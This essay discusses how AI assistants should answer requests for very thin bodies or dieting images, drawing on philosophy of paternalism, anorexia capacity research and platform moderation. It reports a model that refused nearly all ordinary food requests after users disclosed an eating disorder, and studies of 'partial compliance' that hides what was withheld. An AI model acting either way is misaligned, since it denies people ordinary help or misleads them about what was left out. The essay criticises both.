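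Since July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertisements in which a person's body shape, size or skin has been retouched, including paid posts by influencers. Neither this rule nor France's 2017 rule bans retouched pictures, and neither applies to someone who makes themselves look slimmer in a holiday photo and posts it without being paid.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority enforces the advertising industry's own code, which requires advertisers to act responsibly towards consumers and society, and it can have a picture withdrawn. In August 2025 it ruled against two Zara product pictures for making the models look unhealthily thin, partly through lighting and pose, although neither picture mentioned dieting or illness. The authority judged the impression each picture gave rather than the model's actual health, so it could apply the same test to a generated body.

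### Adults whose requests look ordinary

Britain's advertising authority could have a retailer's AI-generated picture of an extremely thin woman withdrawn if it was used to sell a dress, but probably no rule would stop an assistant from supplying the same picture to an adult who asked for it. The EU would require the picture to carry a mark that software can read. OpenAI's limits on extreme beauty standards would not apply to a user it believed to be an adult, and Google's rule concerns instructions rather than pictures.

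Lawmakers left part of this gap on purpose. Early versions of Britain's online safety bill included duties on lawful content that might harm adults, but the government removed them in 2022 after critics argued that they threatened free speech. The final Act instead provides for the largest services to offer adults optional tools for seeing less content that promotes eating disorders. These tools can help people who know such content is bad for them and want to avoid it, but not people who are looking for it.

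A cutoff at 18 also fits eating disorders poorly. Roughly half of people with an eating disorder fell ill as adults. Many who fell ill as teenagers are still ill at 18, when ChatGPT's teen protections and most of the British and European duties stop applying to them.

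## When may an assistant refuse an adult for the adult's own good?

Where no law settles how an assistant should answer an adult, the company running it must decide. When it refuses, the main reason is usually that the answer could harm the person asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. A company may also fear a lawsuit or worry about other people who will see a generated image, so not every refusal is purely paternalistic.

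### The case for letting adults choose

In the best-known argument against paternalism, *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may force or pressure adults only to prevent harm to others. He wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill thought others could argue or plead with a person for that person's own good, but never compel them. An assistant that voices a concern and then makes the requested image would satisfy this principle.

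Under Mill's harm principle, a company can decline to help someone post thinspiration where a feed will show it to people who never looked for it, because the post may harm those people. The case is harder when only the person who asked for the picture will see it.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. One is that adults usually know their own interests better than anyone who interferes. This can sometimes be false, so it supports only a presumption against interfering. The other is that choosing for oneself has value even when the choice is poor.

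Both arguments apply to pictures of thin people. An assistant has very little information about the user, and many reasons for wanting such a picture are harmless. An illustrator may need a ballet dancer or a famine victim, and a naturally thin woman may want to see a coat on a body like her own. People ask about losing weight because a doctor advised it or their knees hurt. Adults also use pictures to work out how they want to look, which is a kind of expression even if nobody else sees the pictures. Winecoff and Klyman also want safeguards to protect free expression and access to information. A commentator in UnHerd (2023) doubted that anyone could separate aspirational pictures of very thin models from thinspiration, and asked when users should be free to decide how they think about their own bodies.

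### When a choice may not be voluntary

Mill allowed an exception for someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. A bystander may pull them back, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism extends this idea to any choice that may not be informed, voluntary or competent. According to *Mill versus paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If the walker knows about the bridge and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let them, though a hard paternalist may still stop them. Arneson, who defends Mill's stricter view, distrusts demanding tests of voluntariness because they can easily turn into tests of whether a choice is sensible.

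Anorexia is a difficult case for soft paternalism because patients can understand the danger and still be unable to act on that knowledge. The psychiatrists Jacinta Tan and Anne Stewart, the medical ethicist Tony Hope and a colleague interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients a standard test of competence, which checks whether people understand the facts about a treatment, apply them to their own case, reason with them and state a choice. The team found in the interviews that the illness could make patients value thinness more and the rest of life less. They argued that the test did not detect this change. *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, points out that the same test had identified more patients with dementia, depression and schizophrenia as impaired than other methods did.

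Ten patients are too few to show how common the problem is, but later interviews with patients aged 15 to 26 described it more fully. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, argue that anorexia can compromise autonomy in four ways. Patients may be unable to do what they have decided to do. Anxiety may drive a decision for which they give other reasons. Their preferences may be unstable, and they may not know which wishes are really their own. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, quote a patient who badly wanted the melon her mother had brought to the hospital. When she tried to eat it, her hands shook and she couldn't, and she didn't know what was stopping her.

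English judges have reasoned in much the same way. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* discusses three cases in which the court found that a woman with anorexia lacked the capacity to decide about treatment. In one, the judge described her compulsion to avoid calories as "the card that trumps all others". An observer of another hearing, quoted in Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), wondered whether any patient with anorexia could pass such a test. If courts treat wanting to stay thin as proof of incapacity, no patient with anorexia can disagree with her doctors and still count as competent.

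Harcarik and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking whether a patient can use her values to make a decision, whatever those values are. The woman who wanted the melon could not, but a patient who consistently ranks thinness above her health might be able to, however much her doctors object. The researchers would find a patient incompetent only if the impairment were substantial and came from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They stress that a diagnosis alone doesn't establish incapacity, and that doctors shouldn't automatically force treatment even on a patient who lacks capacity.

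### From patients to strangers

Specialists disagree about whether someone has the capacity to make decisions, even when they know the person is ill. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders. Only 23% of those in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the US thought that patients with anorexia lacked the capacity to make appropriate decisions. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 diminished capacity.

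An assistant usually doesn't know which users are ill. Suppose that 10,000 adults ask for pictures of very thin people and 200 of them have anorexia. If software correctly flagged 80% of those 200 and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag 160 people with anorexia and 980 without it, so only 14% of the flagged users would have the illness. If a third of those 160 had diminished capacity, as in the study of 70 women, they would be about one in 20 of everyone flagged. Apart from the share with diminished capacity, the starting figures are invented, and real software could do better or worse. But when an illness is uncommon, even fairly accurate software will usually flag more people without it than with it.

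Capacity also depends on the decision being made. Anorexia disturbs thinking about food and weight, but Open Justice Court of Protection describes thinking about money and other matters as relatively unaffected. The studies of patients concern decisions about treatment, sometimes with a life at stake. None tested the separate question of whether someone with anorexia can competently ask for a picture.

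A soft paternalist could reply that nobody needs a diagnosis before warning someone about an unsafe bridge. This is a good argument for asking a question or giving a brief warning, which takes a healthy user a few seconds. It is a weaker argument for refusing, because the assistant doesn't learn from a refusal whether the user's choice was voluntary.

Patients' own views support this distinction. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 people who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them thought doctors should override a patient's refusal of treatment to save their life, and many who had resisted treatment were later grateful for it. But most thought legal compulsion was neither desirable nor helpful when life was not in danger. They also cared less about how much freedom they lost than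 about whether they trusted the people restricting them. Those who resented the restrictions mostly felt staff had dismissed or belittled them.

The researchers recruited through treatment centres and largely missed people who had stayed away from treatment, so the gratitude may be less common than it appears. Even so, these patients accepted compulsion mainly as a way to save lives, and refusing to generate an image will seldom save a life.

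### Withholding help and restricting liberty

A refusal arguably restricts nobody. A portrait painter who turns down a commission leaves the customer free to find another painter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money and leaves that child's share in a sibling's care. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. Users have no general claim on a company's image generator either.

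The comparison with the painter would weaken if a few companies ran all the good image generators and adopted the same rules. Mill feared social pressure as well as the law, partly because such pressure "leaves fewer means of escape". At present a user can usually try another service, so one company's refusal interferes only mildly and needs less justification than a government ban would.

Deceiving users is harder to justify than openly refusing them. If an assistant secretly drew the body larger than requested, or falsely claimed that it couldn't draw it, the user wouldn't know that anyone had interfered. A user who is openly refused can object or go elsewhere.

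### Companies that profit from attention

Mill was stricter with sellers than with buyers. He thought adults should be free to drink, and he opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get. But he thought dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restricting them in ways that would otherwise violate liberty.

Platforms that sell advertising have a comparable interest in keeping people looking. This gives them stronger duties over what they promote than over what they supply on request. If a feed shows more and more thin bodies to someone who lingers on them, or an assistant ends an answer by offering a leaner version, the user hasn't asked for this, so the company can hold back without overriding a choice. Suspicion is also sensible when a company defends its most profitable features as respect for autonomy. But a company's profits don't make its users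 less competent, so they can't by themselves justify refusing an adult's considered request.

Choosing default images raises fewer objections, because a generator asked for "a woman" has to draw some kind of body. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as a change in how choices are presented that predictably affects behaviour without removing options. Showing varied bodies unless the user asks for a thin one would be a nudge. They justify nudges by the goals people already have, so their argument doesn't support changing the picture when someone has asked for a thin body.

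### What people lose when platforms remove their posts

The evidence on the harms of restriction comes mainly from social media. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing online communities and interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. A woman they call Grace was posting about trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin. She felt ashamed and "unworthy to be seen".

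Other participants compared their accounts to diaries. One had reread her old posts during recovery and noticed that her obsessive thoughts were becoming less frequent. People also lost friends who had supported them. After Reddit banned a large eating disorder community in 2018, a former member who had been trying to recover wrote about an urge to purge. Another woman felt insulted when a diet-tracking app closed her account and gave her a helpline number. She felt that such referrals meant "now please go away".

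These harms are real, but the study can't show how common they are or whether they outweigh the benefits of moderation. Feuston and colleagues chose people who had lost content and did not measure whether others benefited from no longer seeing it. Some participants were in recovery, but others belonged to communities that shared thinspiration, and one described posting it herself.

Lax moderation can also do harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. People looked for support on all three, but communities that amplified pro-anorexia talk formed on X, which moderated less strictly. The platforms also differ in their users and design, so moderation may not explain the whole difference.

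People should usually lose less when an assistant declines to make a picture than when a platform deletes their diary or breaks up their community. But being treated as ill could be just as insulting, especially to someone who isn't.

### Thin people, and people who say they are ill

Grace's experience also supports the objection that treating thin bodies as dangerous stigmatises thin people. Some people are thin by build, and others because of cancer or a bowel disease. If an assistant won't show a dress on a body like theirs, they may reasonably conclude that the company finds their bodies unacceptable. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard (2018) asks at what point visible bones turn a picture into promotion of anorexia, and what would happen if the body were a man's. A rule that moderators applied only to women would also be sexist.

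The objection succeeds against rules that treat thinness alone as a warning sign. It has less force against rules about encouragement to starve or about bodies too emaciated to survive. It doesn't count against showing more varied bodies by default, because thin people are already heavily represented in generated pictures and could still ask for bodies like their own.

People with eating disorders face a different stigma if an assistant treats them as incompetent once they mention their illness. In the tests by Pucci and colleagues described earlier, one model refused nearly all ordinary food requests after statements that disclosed an eating disorder or raised other concerns. Refusing in this way penalises people for being honest and withholds ordinary help with meals from those who may badly need it.

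### Does weight-loss advice ever help more than it harms?

The specialists whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed disagreed on this question. Aaron Flores, a dietitian, said that people treat many ideas about weight loss as truths although they are "not effective at all". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the team behind Tessa, made the narrower criticism that a chatbot's answer can follow the guidelines and suit most people yet be wrong for someone with an eating disorder. Christine Peat, who directs a national centre for eating disorders, pointed out that a chatbot can't know whether the person asking has one.

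The disagreement affects how much users lose when an assistant refuses. They lose nothing if the advice is worthless, but if it is sound for most people, a blanket refusal withholds something useful from many users to protect a few. Winecoff and Klyman don't report how the 15 experts divided. Most of these experts work with eating disorders, so they see many people whom dieting has harmed. Doctors who treat type 2 diabetes, which weight loss can improve, would probably answer differently.

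### Users under 18

Mill excluded children from his principle, and most later philosophers have agreed. Anyone who wants to interfere with an adult's choice has to justify doing so, whereas for a child it is the person objecting to the interference who has to justify the objection. A company therefore doesn't need to show that a 14-year-old's choice was involuntary before limiting it, which makes separate rules for minors easier to defend. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* adds that starvation can affect competence early in severe anorexia, and that some young patients deny being ill.

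But most teenagers who ask about clothes or exercise are not ill, and they too benefit from information, especially if they are afraid to ask their parents. Age is also a crude measure of judgement, because nobody becomes competent overnight at 18. Software can also mistake an adult for a teenager and impose a child's limits on someone entitled to choose.

### Can an earlier request bind a later one?

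Suppose a user recovering from anorexia tells an assistant to hide all diet content, and three months later asks it for a diet plan. The first request is a precommitment, a decision that limits one's own later choices. Dworkin discusses the example of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind. Dworkin thinks the sailors were entitled to keep him tied up, since Odysseus had wanted protection against exactly this change.

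Holding the user to the earlier request could therefore respect their autonomy rather than override it. The unstable preferences that Hope and colleagues describe make this more plausible, as does the later gratitude of patients who resisted treatment. But Odysseus knew when the danger would end, whereas the user may have recovered since making the request, or may have wanted only to stop seeing diet advertisements. Mill thought that people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up all later freedom. It would be a similar mistake, though a much smaller one, to create a setting that the user could never change.

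Precommitment can also help sustain an eating disorder. Someone with anorexia might tell an assistant never to suggest a meal, or to hold them to a severe diet however much they later protest. If earlier instructions always overrode later ones, the assistant would have to obey these too. It may not help to ask which request comes from the "real" person, and an assistant is in no position to decide that. The Hastings Center's *Study of women with anorexia nervosa finds inner conflicts* (2011) describes patients who distinguished an anorexic self from an authentic one, but the researchers did not know whether the distinction helped people recover.

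The better reason to favour a user's earlier request to hide diet content is that keeping the content hidden for a while does little harm and is easy to reverse. If the user later asks to see it, an assistant could remind them of the earlier request and ask whether they want to change it, perhaps after a short delay. This treats the earlier request as strong evidence of what the user wants, without making it permanent.

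### Principles most parties could accept

Mill's followers, soft paternalists and most clinicians could probably agree that an assistant may express concern, but shouldn't deceive users or infer illness from a liking for thin bodies. They could also accept that a company needs a better reason to refuse a request than to ask a question, and that it should be more careful with minors and with content that nobody requested. An assistant should respect limits that users set for themselves, as long as there is a way to lift them.

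Soft and hard paternalists would still disagree about an adult who understands the danger, seems to be choosing freely and wants, as a personal target, a picture of a body too thin to survive. A soft paternalist would have no grounds left to interfere, while a hard paternalist would refuse. Many clinicians would doubt that anyone could want this freely, which brings back the problem of treating a wish as proof of incapacity. Mill would not have forbidden the picture, but his principle does not oblige a company to draw it. *On Liberty* rejects "selfish indifference" to other people's good.

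A company could also decline to make an idealised body image because it doesn't want to take part, as a painter might, and that isn't paternalism. Refusing seems the better choice here, since a competent adult loses little by not getting the picture and an ill one could be using it to make their illness worse. Ordinary weight-loss advice is different, because refusing it could do healthy people much more harm.

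## How should an assistant answer requests for extreme thinness or dieting images?

An assistant should treat most requests about slim bodies and food as ordinary. It should set firm limits on a few tools and refuse outright only requests that show clear signs of illness or ask for a body nobody could survive in. These recommendations and the answers to the six sample requests below are editorial judgements. Nobody appears to have tested a complete policy of this kind.

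### Three policies, each at its strongest

One policy is to answer unless a request openly promotes illness. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, made the best case for a similar policy when ChatGPT gained a new image generator. Jang (2025) argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that AI company staff shouldn't decide what people may create, and that small everyday benefits always look trivial beside an imagined worst case. ChatGPT had previously refused requests such as "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavy was offensive. Under this policy, the assistant also doesn't have to guess about anyone's health, so it has no such guesses to store and insults few people.

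Its weakness is that people who are ill seldom promote illness openly. Wang and colleagues, who tested models on questions from an eating disorder forum, point out that people can experience disordered eating as progress towards a personal goal. They may then ask for help with that goal in ordinary words, without realising that anything is wrong.

A company could instead refuse the whole category. Everyone would get the same answer, whatever their size and whether or not they had mentioned an illness, and asking again would not change it. Most users would lose very little if the assistant refused to make pictures of emaciated bodies.

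But Wang and colleagues argue that refusing questions about food, exercise and appearance would treat ordinary concerns as illness and withhold useful guidance. OpenAI warns developers that poorly defined safety rules can lead to overly broad filtering. People also find ways round blanket bans. Winecoff and Klyman describe research on what happened after Instagram restricted searches for certain eating disorder tags. Users changed the spellings, and those who adopted the new ones took part more and endorsed the content more strongly. The restrictions didn't keep them away, but those users may have been the most committed to begin with, so the research doesn't show that the restrictions made anyone worse.

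Under the third policy, the assistant adjusts its response to the request, the tool and any signs that the user is vulnerable. This comes closest to what clinicians do when they judge, partly from a person's tone, history and body language, whether a question about diet reflects an illness. An assistant lacks most of this information, so it will make mistakes and answer inconsistently. The policy also gives companies a reason to collect more data about their users.

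The graded policy is still the best of the three, provided the grade depends mainly on the request and the tool, which the assistant can observe. Signs of vulnerability should count most when users state them. A graded policy can include a few kinds of request that the assistant always refuses, as long as each is narrow, such as rating people's bodies.

### Six responses, from least to most intrusive

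The examples below suppose that an adult asks for a picture of a very thin woman in a summer dress.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Fulfil the request | Make the picture |
| Fulfil it with varied bodies by default | If the user had asked only for "a woman", show women of several sizes |
| Ask about the purpose | Ask whether the picture is for a drawing or for choosing a dress |
| Offer a near alternative | Show the dress on a hanger or a mannequin |
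| Decline one element and explain | Draw a slim woman who doesn't look starved, and say so |
| Decline and offer support | Make no picture, give the reason and mention where to find help |

The order is approximate. Asking a question doesn't withhold anything, but some people would rather get an image of a mannequin than explain themselves to a machine. Because users can make up an answer, asking is more useful for learning what honest users need than for detecting dishonesty.

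How an assistant declines a request greatly affects how people feel about it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate answers to ambiguous requests while imagining either a harmless or a harmful motive. Participants disliked flat refusals most. Among the answers that withheld something, they least minded "partial compliance", in which the assistant gave deliberately vague, general information without admitting that anything was missing. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

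That result is a poor guide to safety, because participants liked full compliance best even when they were imagining a harmful motive. They were also playing a role and judging single answers, on topics such as offensive jokes and privacy rather than body image. Being vague while hiding it is also mildly deceptive. Wang and colleagues, whose grading criteria build on specialists' advice, give only a medium grade to an answer that sidesteps a worrying disclosure. To earn the best grade, an assistant must decline clearly, respond to the user's specific request and gently raise the concern.

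An assistant that partially complies can give the user something relevant without hiding what it left out. It could say, "Here's the dress on a mannequin. I don't draw bodies this thin." Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that users will like this a little less than a vague reply, but it is honest about what is missing.

Raising a concern can also be a mistake. In their criteria for health advice, Wang and colleagues caution against assuming that a user has an eating disorder when nothing suggests it. If someone wants a thin figure for a poster, the assistant should provide it or briefly explain why it won't, without a talk about diet culture.

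### Retrieving, generating and editing

Pictures that an assistant retrieves mostly show real people, and a company can check them in advance. Refusing to retrieve them would hide real thin people, so an assistant should rarely refuse to show a single picture. The larger risk is showing many similar bodies in a row, which a platform can reduce by including a wider range of bodies.

Generated pictures need more caution because they may show a body that nobody could have, and no moderator sees them first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes automatic checks on the written request, any uploaded photo and the finished picture. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and 685 of the 3,112 pictures generated in the standard mode broke its rules. Checking the request alone would have caught 77% of the 685, checking the images alone 87%,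 and doing both 96%.

Those figures cover all kinds of forbidden content, such as violence and sexual images, and don't measure thinness specifically. A check on the request would probably do worse for thinness, because a request like "a model in a summer dress, slimmer" contains no alarming words. A check on the finished picture could catch an emaciated body, but only if the company had defined "emaciated" carefully enough to avoid flagging naturally thin people.

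In the generator's reasoning mode, only 6.7% of pictures broke the rules before any were blocked, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures. The same approach could work well for requests about bodies, as long as the assistant tells the user what it changed.

Requests to edit a user's own photo justify the strictest limits. In an experiment by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz (2024), participants used a filter that slimmed their own faces, watched someone else use it, or used a filter that didn't change their appearance. PsyPost's *Social self-comparison* reports that slimming one's own image had worse effects than either alternative, including on body image and the wish to lose weight. The filter changed faces rather than bodies, and the British Psychological Society points out that nearly all the participants were white and many hadn't grown up with such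 filters. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that altering one's own image can be worse than seeing the same change to someone else's.

Surveys fit this result but add little to it. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* describes two surveys of 780 people in India. Those whose filtered faces came closer to their ideal selves used AI beauty filters more. The resemblance that makes these tools risky may also attract people to them.

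### Six requests

"Outfits for a slim figure" is a request about fit. The word "slim" describes the user's build or the look they want, and neither is a sign of illness. An assistant should show the clothes on slim models of different ages, heights and skin colours, without mentioning weight, asking questions or offering an even slimmer version. If the user is ill, they will see one more page of slim models on a platform that already has millions of such pictures. If the assistant refused, it would be telling naturally thin people that their bodies are a problem. Refusing a healthy user would be a far more common mistake than answering an ill one, so the assistant should answer.

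Fashion illustrators routinely lengthen the legs and narrow the body, so a fashion student who wants a runway drawing is asking for a conventional style. The assistant can't check that the user is a student, so its answer shouldn't depend on that. It could draw clothes on a tall, thin, stylised figure for any adult. If the user's focus moved away from the clothes, for example to making the body look more starved or adding the user's own face, the assistant could keep drawing the clothes and decline those changes. Refusing from the start would get in the way of legitimate coursework. If the user had another motive, a stylised drawing would probably affect them less than a realistic picture of themselves, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

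An adult taking prescribed weight-loss medicine who asks for a board of meals should get one. The newer drugs reduce appetite, so the user may find it hard to eat well on small portions. The assistant could ask what the prescriber or dietitian has advised and which foods the user tolerates, then choose ordinary, varied meals. It should leave out calorie targets, before-and-after pictures and praise for losing weight. A wish to eat as little as possible, a history of an eating disorder that the prescriber doesn't know about, or an attempt to get the medicine without a prescription would be more worrying. Ashley Moskovich, one of the specialists Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, was concerned about people looking for substances that mimic these drugs.

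Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, an unqualified personal meal plan could count as high risk. That standard is reasonable for replies to an eating disorder forum but too strict for this patient, who would otherwise have to rely on search results. If the assistant is wrong and the user has a restrictive illness, a board of balanced meals is one of the less harmful things it could have provided.

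"Make me thinner in this photo" is the hardest of the six requests. An image-editing assistant on a lifestyle platform should decline to reshape the body and explain that it doesn't do this for anyone. It can offer to correct lens distortion, which sometimes widens people near the edge of a photo, or to improve the light, crop or background. The assistant can decide mainly from the kind of edit requested, so it needn't assess the user. If the user asks repeatedly or already looks very thin, it has reason to add a kind word to the technical explanation.

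This rule has considerable drawbacks. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* cites a UK survey in which about 90% of young women said they used a filter or edited photos before posting. Much of that editing may only change colours, but an adult who wants a narrower waist in a wedding photo usually has a harmless reason and can easily find another app. The best evidence of harm comes from an experiment on faces rather than bodies. A general photo editor for adults could therefore reasonably allow one modest change and refuse further ones. Lifestyle platforms have more reason to be strict because they also store the images of ideal bodies that users collect, and a user could edit a photo repeatedly to match them.

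The limit should apply to making people look larger as well as thinner. In 2025 TikTok withdrew a filter that made people look larger. RNZ's *TikTok pulls problematic 'chubby filter'* quotes a critic who said people were talking about using it to scare themselves into eating less. Jang's objection to refusing "make this person heavier" is a good one if the assistant would have made the person thinner, but it doesn't apply to an editor that won't reshape anyone's body. For pictures of invented people, larger bodies should be at least as easy to get as thin ones.

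A request for a goal-body board in pro-anorexia language contains two strong warning signs. The user wants the bodies as personal targets and describes them in the words of communities that promote the illness. The assistant should decline to make the board and explain why in a sentence or two. It should express concern without diagnosing the user, mention an eating disorder organisation in their country and continue the conversation. A helpline number alone can seem dismissive, as it did to the woman whose diet-tracking account was closed. If the user describes an emergency, such as collapsing or thinking about suicide, the assistant should put emergency help first.

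The assistant should judge such a request by its meaning, since lists of banned words fail once people change the spelling. Some people using this language will be researchers, worried parents or patients in recovery. A mistaken refusal does them little harm, because they can explain why they are asking and the assistant can give them information without building the board. The most harmful mistake in any of the six cases would be to build it for someone who is ill, giving them a personal set of targets and possibly offering to add more.

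An assistant shouldn't rate a user's body, whether the user is 15 or an adult. Winecoff and Klyman list attractiveness ratings among the answers that reinforce negative beliefs. "You look great" is also a rating, and it encourages the user to ask again. With a 15-year-old, the assistant could say that it doesn't rate bodies, ask what prompted the question and suggest talking to a parent, a school nurse or another trusted adult. Signs that call for more urgency include skipped meals, vomiting, self-harm, or another person pressing the teenager for photos.

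OpenAI says its models should treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults, and that is a sensible tone here. A 25-year-old mistaken for a teenager misses only a meaningless number. A cold refusal would be a worse mistake, because a teenager may then take the question to a service that answers it.

### Signs that appear slowly

Suppose someone asks for holiday outfits, then for the same outfits on a slimmer model, then on a slimmer one still, and mentions feeling guilty about dinner. None of these messages would justify a refusal on its own. Winecoff and Klyman point out that harm can build up over many exchanges that look innocent individually. Detecting it would require software that tracks changes in the user's emotional state. Such software is unreliable, and companies would have to keep more data about every user.

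An assistant can deal with part of this problem by counting requests to make the same body thinner. After two or three, it could say that it won't go further and return to the clothes. It needs no opinion about the user's health to do this, and it can discard the count when the conversation ends.

The remark about dinner is a different kind of sign. Wang and colleagues list guilt after eating, fear of gaining weight and anxiety about eating with others among the cues that models should recognise. But many healthy people feel guilty after a large meal, so a single remark justifies asking a friendly question and dropping the subject of dieting, but not refusing the request. Richard Lopez, another of Winecoff and Klyman's experts, thought that an AI tool should stop when a young person is venting and feels terrible about themselves. Stopping would keep the tool from making the mood worse, but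 the young person could feel hung up on, so it seems better to turn the conversation towards a person who could help.

A count that ends with the conversation offers no protection in the next one. If a user discloses an eating disorder, the assistant could ask whether to remember it and explain what that would change. Some people who are ill will say no, and the assistant will then treat them like anyone else in later conversations. This is a real drawback, but the alternative is for companies to keep health records on people without their consent.

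### Wrong ages and inferred illnesses

Age-estimation software can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them under 18, and its software misclassifies 10% of minors and 5% of adults. The service would treat 1,000 minors as adults and 4,500 adults as minors, so a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. When OpenAI is unsure whether a user is under 18, it assumes they are, which protects more teenagers but also puts more adults in the teenage version. Those adults can correct the error by proving their age, but they may give up some privacy to do so.

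Errors in judging a user's age matter less when the teenage and adult versions of an assistant are more alike. If neither version will rate anyone's body or reshape it in a photo, those protections still apply to a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult. Age-based rules can then cover other requests, such as those for weight-loss plans, which an adult may have good reason to want.

Inferring an illness from what someone saves, searches for or lingers on creates health information the person never gave. EU law gives health data extra protection, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that sensitive data include facts revealed only indirectly. The information could also harm the person directly. Winecoff and Klyman describe interviews with people who had a history of disordered eating and felt that weight-loss advertisements were following them. The advertisements revived old fixations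 in some who had made progress.

A company that labelled users as vulnerable in order to protect them could produce the same result if the label reached its advertising system. Signs of illness should therefore affect only the assistant's answer in the current conversation, unless the user agrees to more. A platform can limit how many similar bodies appear in a row in everyone's feed without keeping a list of people who might be ill. Wang and colleagues warn against using their findings to profile users or infer diagnoses from demographic characteristics.

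### The same protection at every size

A policy based on detecting thin bodies will miss many people who are ill. The models tested earlier were much less cautious with larger users, which can have severe consequences. Sharon Maxwell, the activist who exposed Tessa's advice, told Winecoff and Klyman that encouragement to lose weight can let someone like her go "undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years and then almost die".

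An assistant should therefore respond to what people describe doing and feeling, such as skipping meals or being afraid to eat, and not ask for their weight to decide how seriously to take them. A larger person who wants the goal-body board should get the same refusal and offer of help as a thin one. The flat rule on photo editing helps here because it keeps an assistant from deciding that some bodies should be thinner.

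An assistant can treat people of all sizes equally and still help larger people with their weight. A patient on prescribed weight-loss medicine has a medical reason to lose weight, but may also have an eating disorder. The assistant can help with the patient's diet while taking a remark about guilt or skipping meals as seriously as it would from anyone else.

### Designs that don't require guessing

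Narrow tools avoid many of these judgements. If an image editor can't reshape people, its makers don't need a policy on who may ask for that. A clothes try-on, for example, could keep the outline of the body unchanged, just as Pinterest's make-up try-on adds make-up without altering the face.

Pinterest has also changed which bodies appear when users don't specify a body type. Pinterest (2023) announced that it would use its body type technology to show a wider range of bodies in search results and related Pins for women's fashion and weddings. According to *Pinterest’s new body technology aims to increase plus-size representation* (Sandler, 2023), the system does this whether or not users have asked for plus-size people, so someone searching for an evening outfit doesn't have to mention size to see a body like their own.

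The following year, Pinterest (2024) added a filter to the same kinds of search that let users choose among four ranges of body type, so the company didn't have to infer their preference. If a user picks the same range twice, Pinterest offers to save the choice on the user's device. By October 2024 the filter was available in eight countries, and the company planned to extend it to men's fashion.

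Pinterest reported that people who used the filter had a 66% higher engagement rate per session than people who hadn't. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because people who use filters were probably more engaged to begin with, and engagement doesn't measure how people feel about their bodies. The experiments on varied bodies are a better reason to expect the default to help somewhat. Both features were limited to fashion and weddings, but variety may matter more on workout and diet boards.

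The filter can also narrow what people see, since a user could choose the range with the thinnest bodies and save it. Pinterest should probably still offer that range, because thin shoppers have as much reason as anyone to see clothes on bodies like theirs. But it could choose not to apply the saved choice to searches about food and exercise, and could keep mixing other bodies into recommendations the user didn't request.

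Platforms could also give users direct control over diet content. In Axios' report, the therapist Zoë Bisbing suggests searching for terms such as "body acceptance" to bring more varied bodies into a feed. This is free, but it leaves the work to the user and depends on how the platform's software responds. A single switch to hide content about dieting and weight loss would be more dependable. It should cover saved and recommended pictures, advertisements, and anything the assistant writes or draws. A more specific setting could keep recipes but remove their calorie counts.

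The platform should offer the switch to everyone, without asking why they want it. Many people are just tired of diets, and if enough of them use the switch, having it on reveals little about anyone's health. If the platform offered it only after worrying searches, users would realise that the company had singled them out. People drawn to diet content are unlikely to turn the switch on, though, so the platform would still need varied defaults and limits on its tools.

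## How can one tell whether a policy works?

A company that adopted varied defaults and limits on its tools would still need to check whether its assistant follows the policy, whether the policy changes what people see and do, and whether people are better off. An assistant could refuse every request for a picture of an emaciated body while its users got the same pictures from another app. People could also see fewer such pictures without feeling any better.

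### Building a test set

To check whether an assistant follows a policy, testers send it a fixed set of requests and grade the answers. The set should mix harmful, ambiguous and harmless requests. For example, asking for a board of starved bodies to use as personal targets is harmful, while asking for a coat on a slim model is harmless. The ambiguous requests are the hardest to write. Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* describes popular videos in which people show what they eat in a day. Some show balanced meals and others hardly any food, so a request for "a day of eating" could lead to either. Such requests usually have more than one acceptable answer, so testers should write down the acceptable answers before they see any results.

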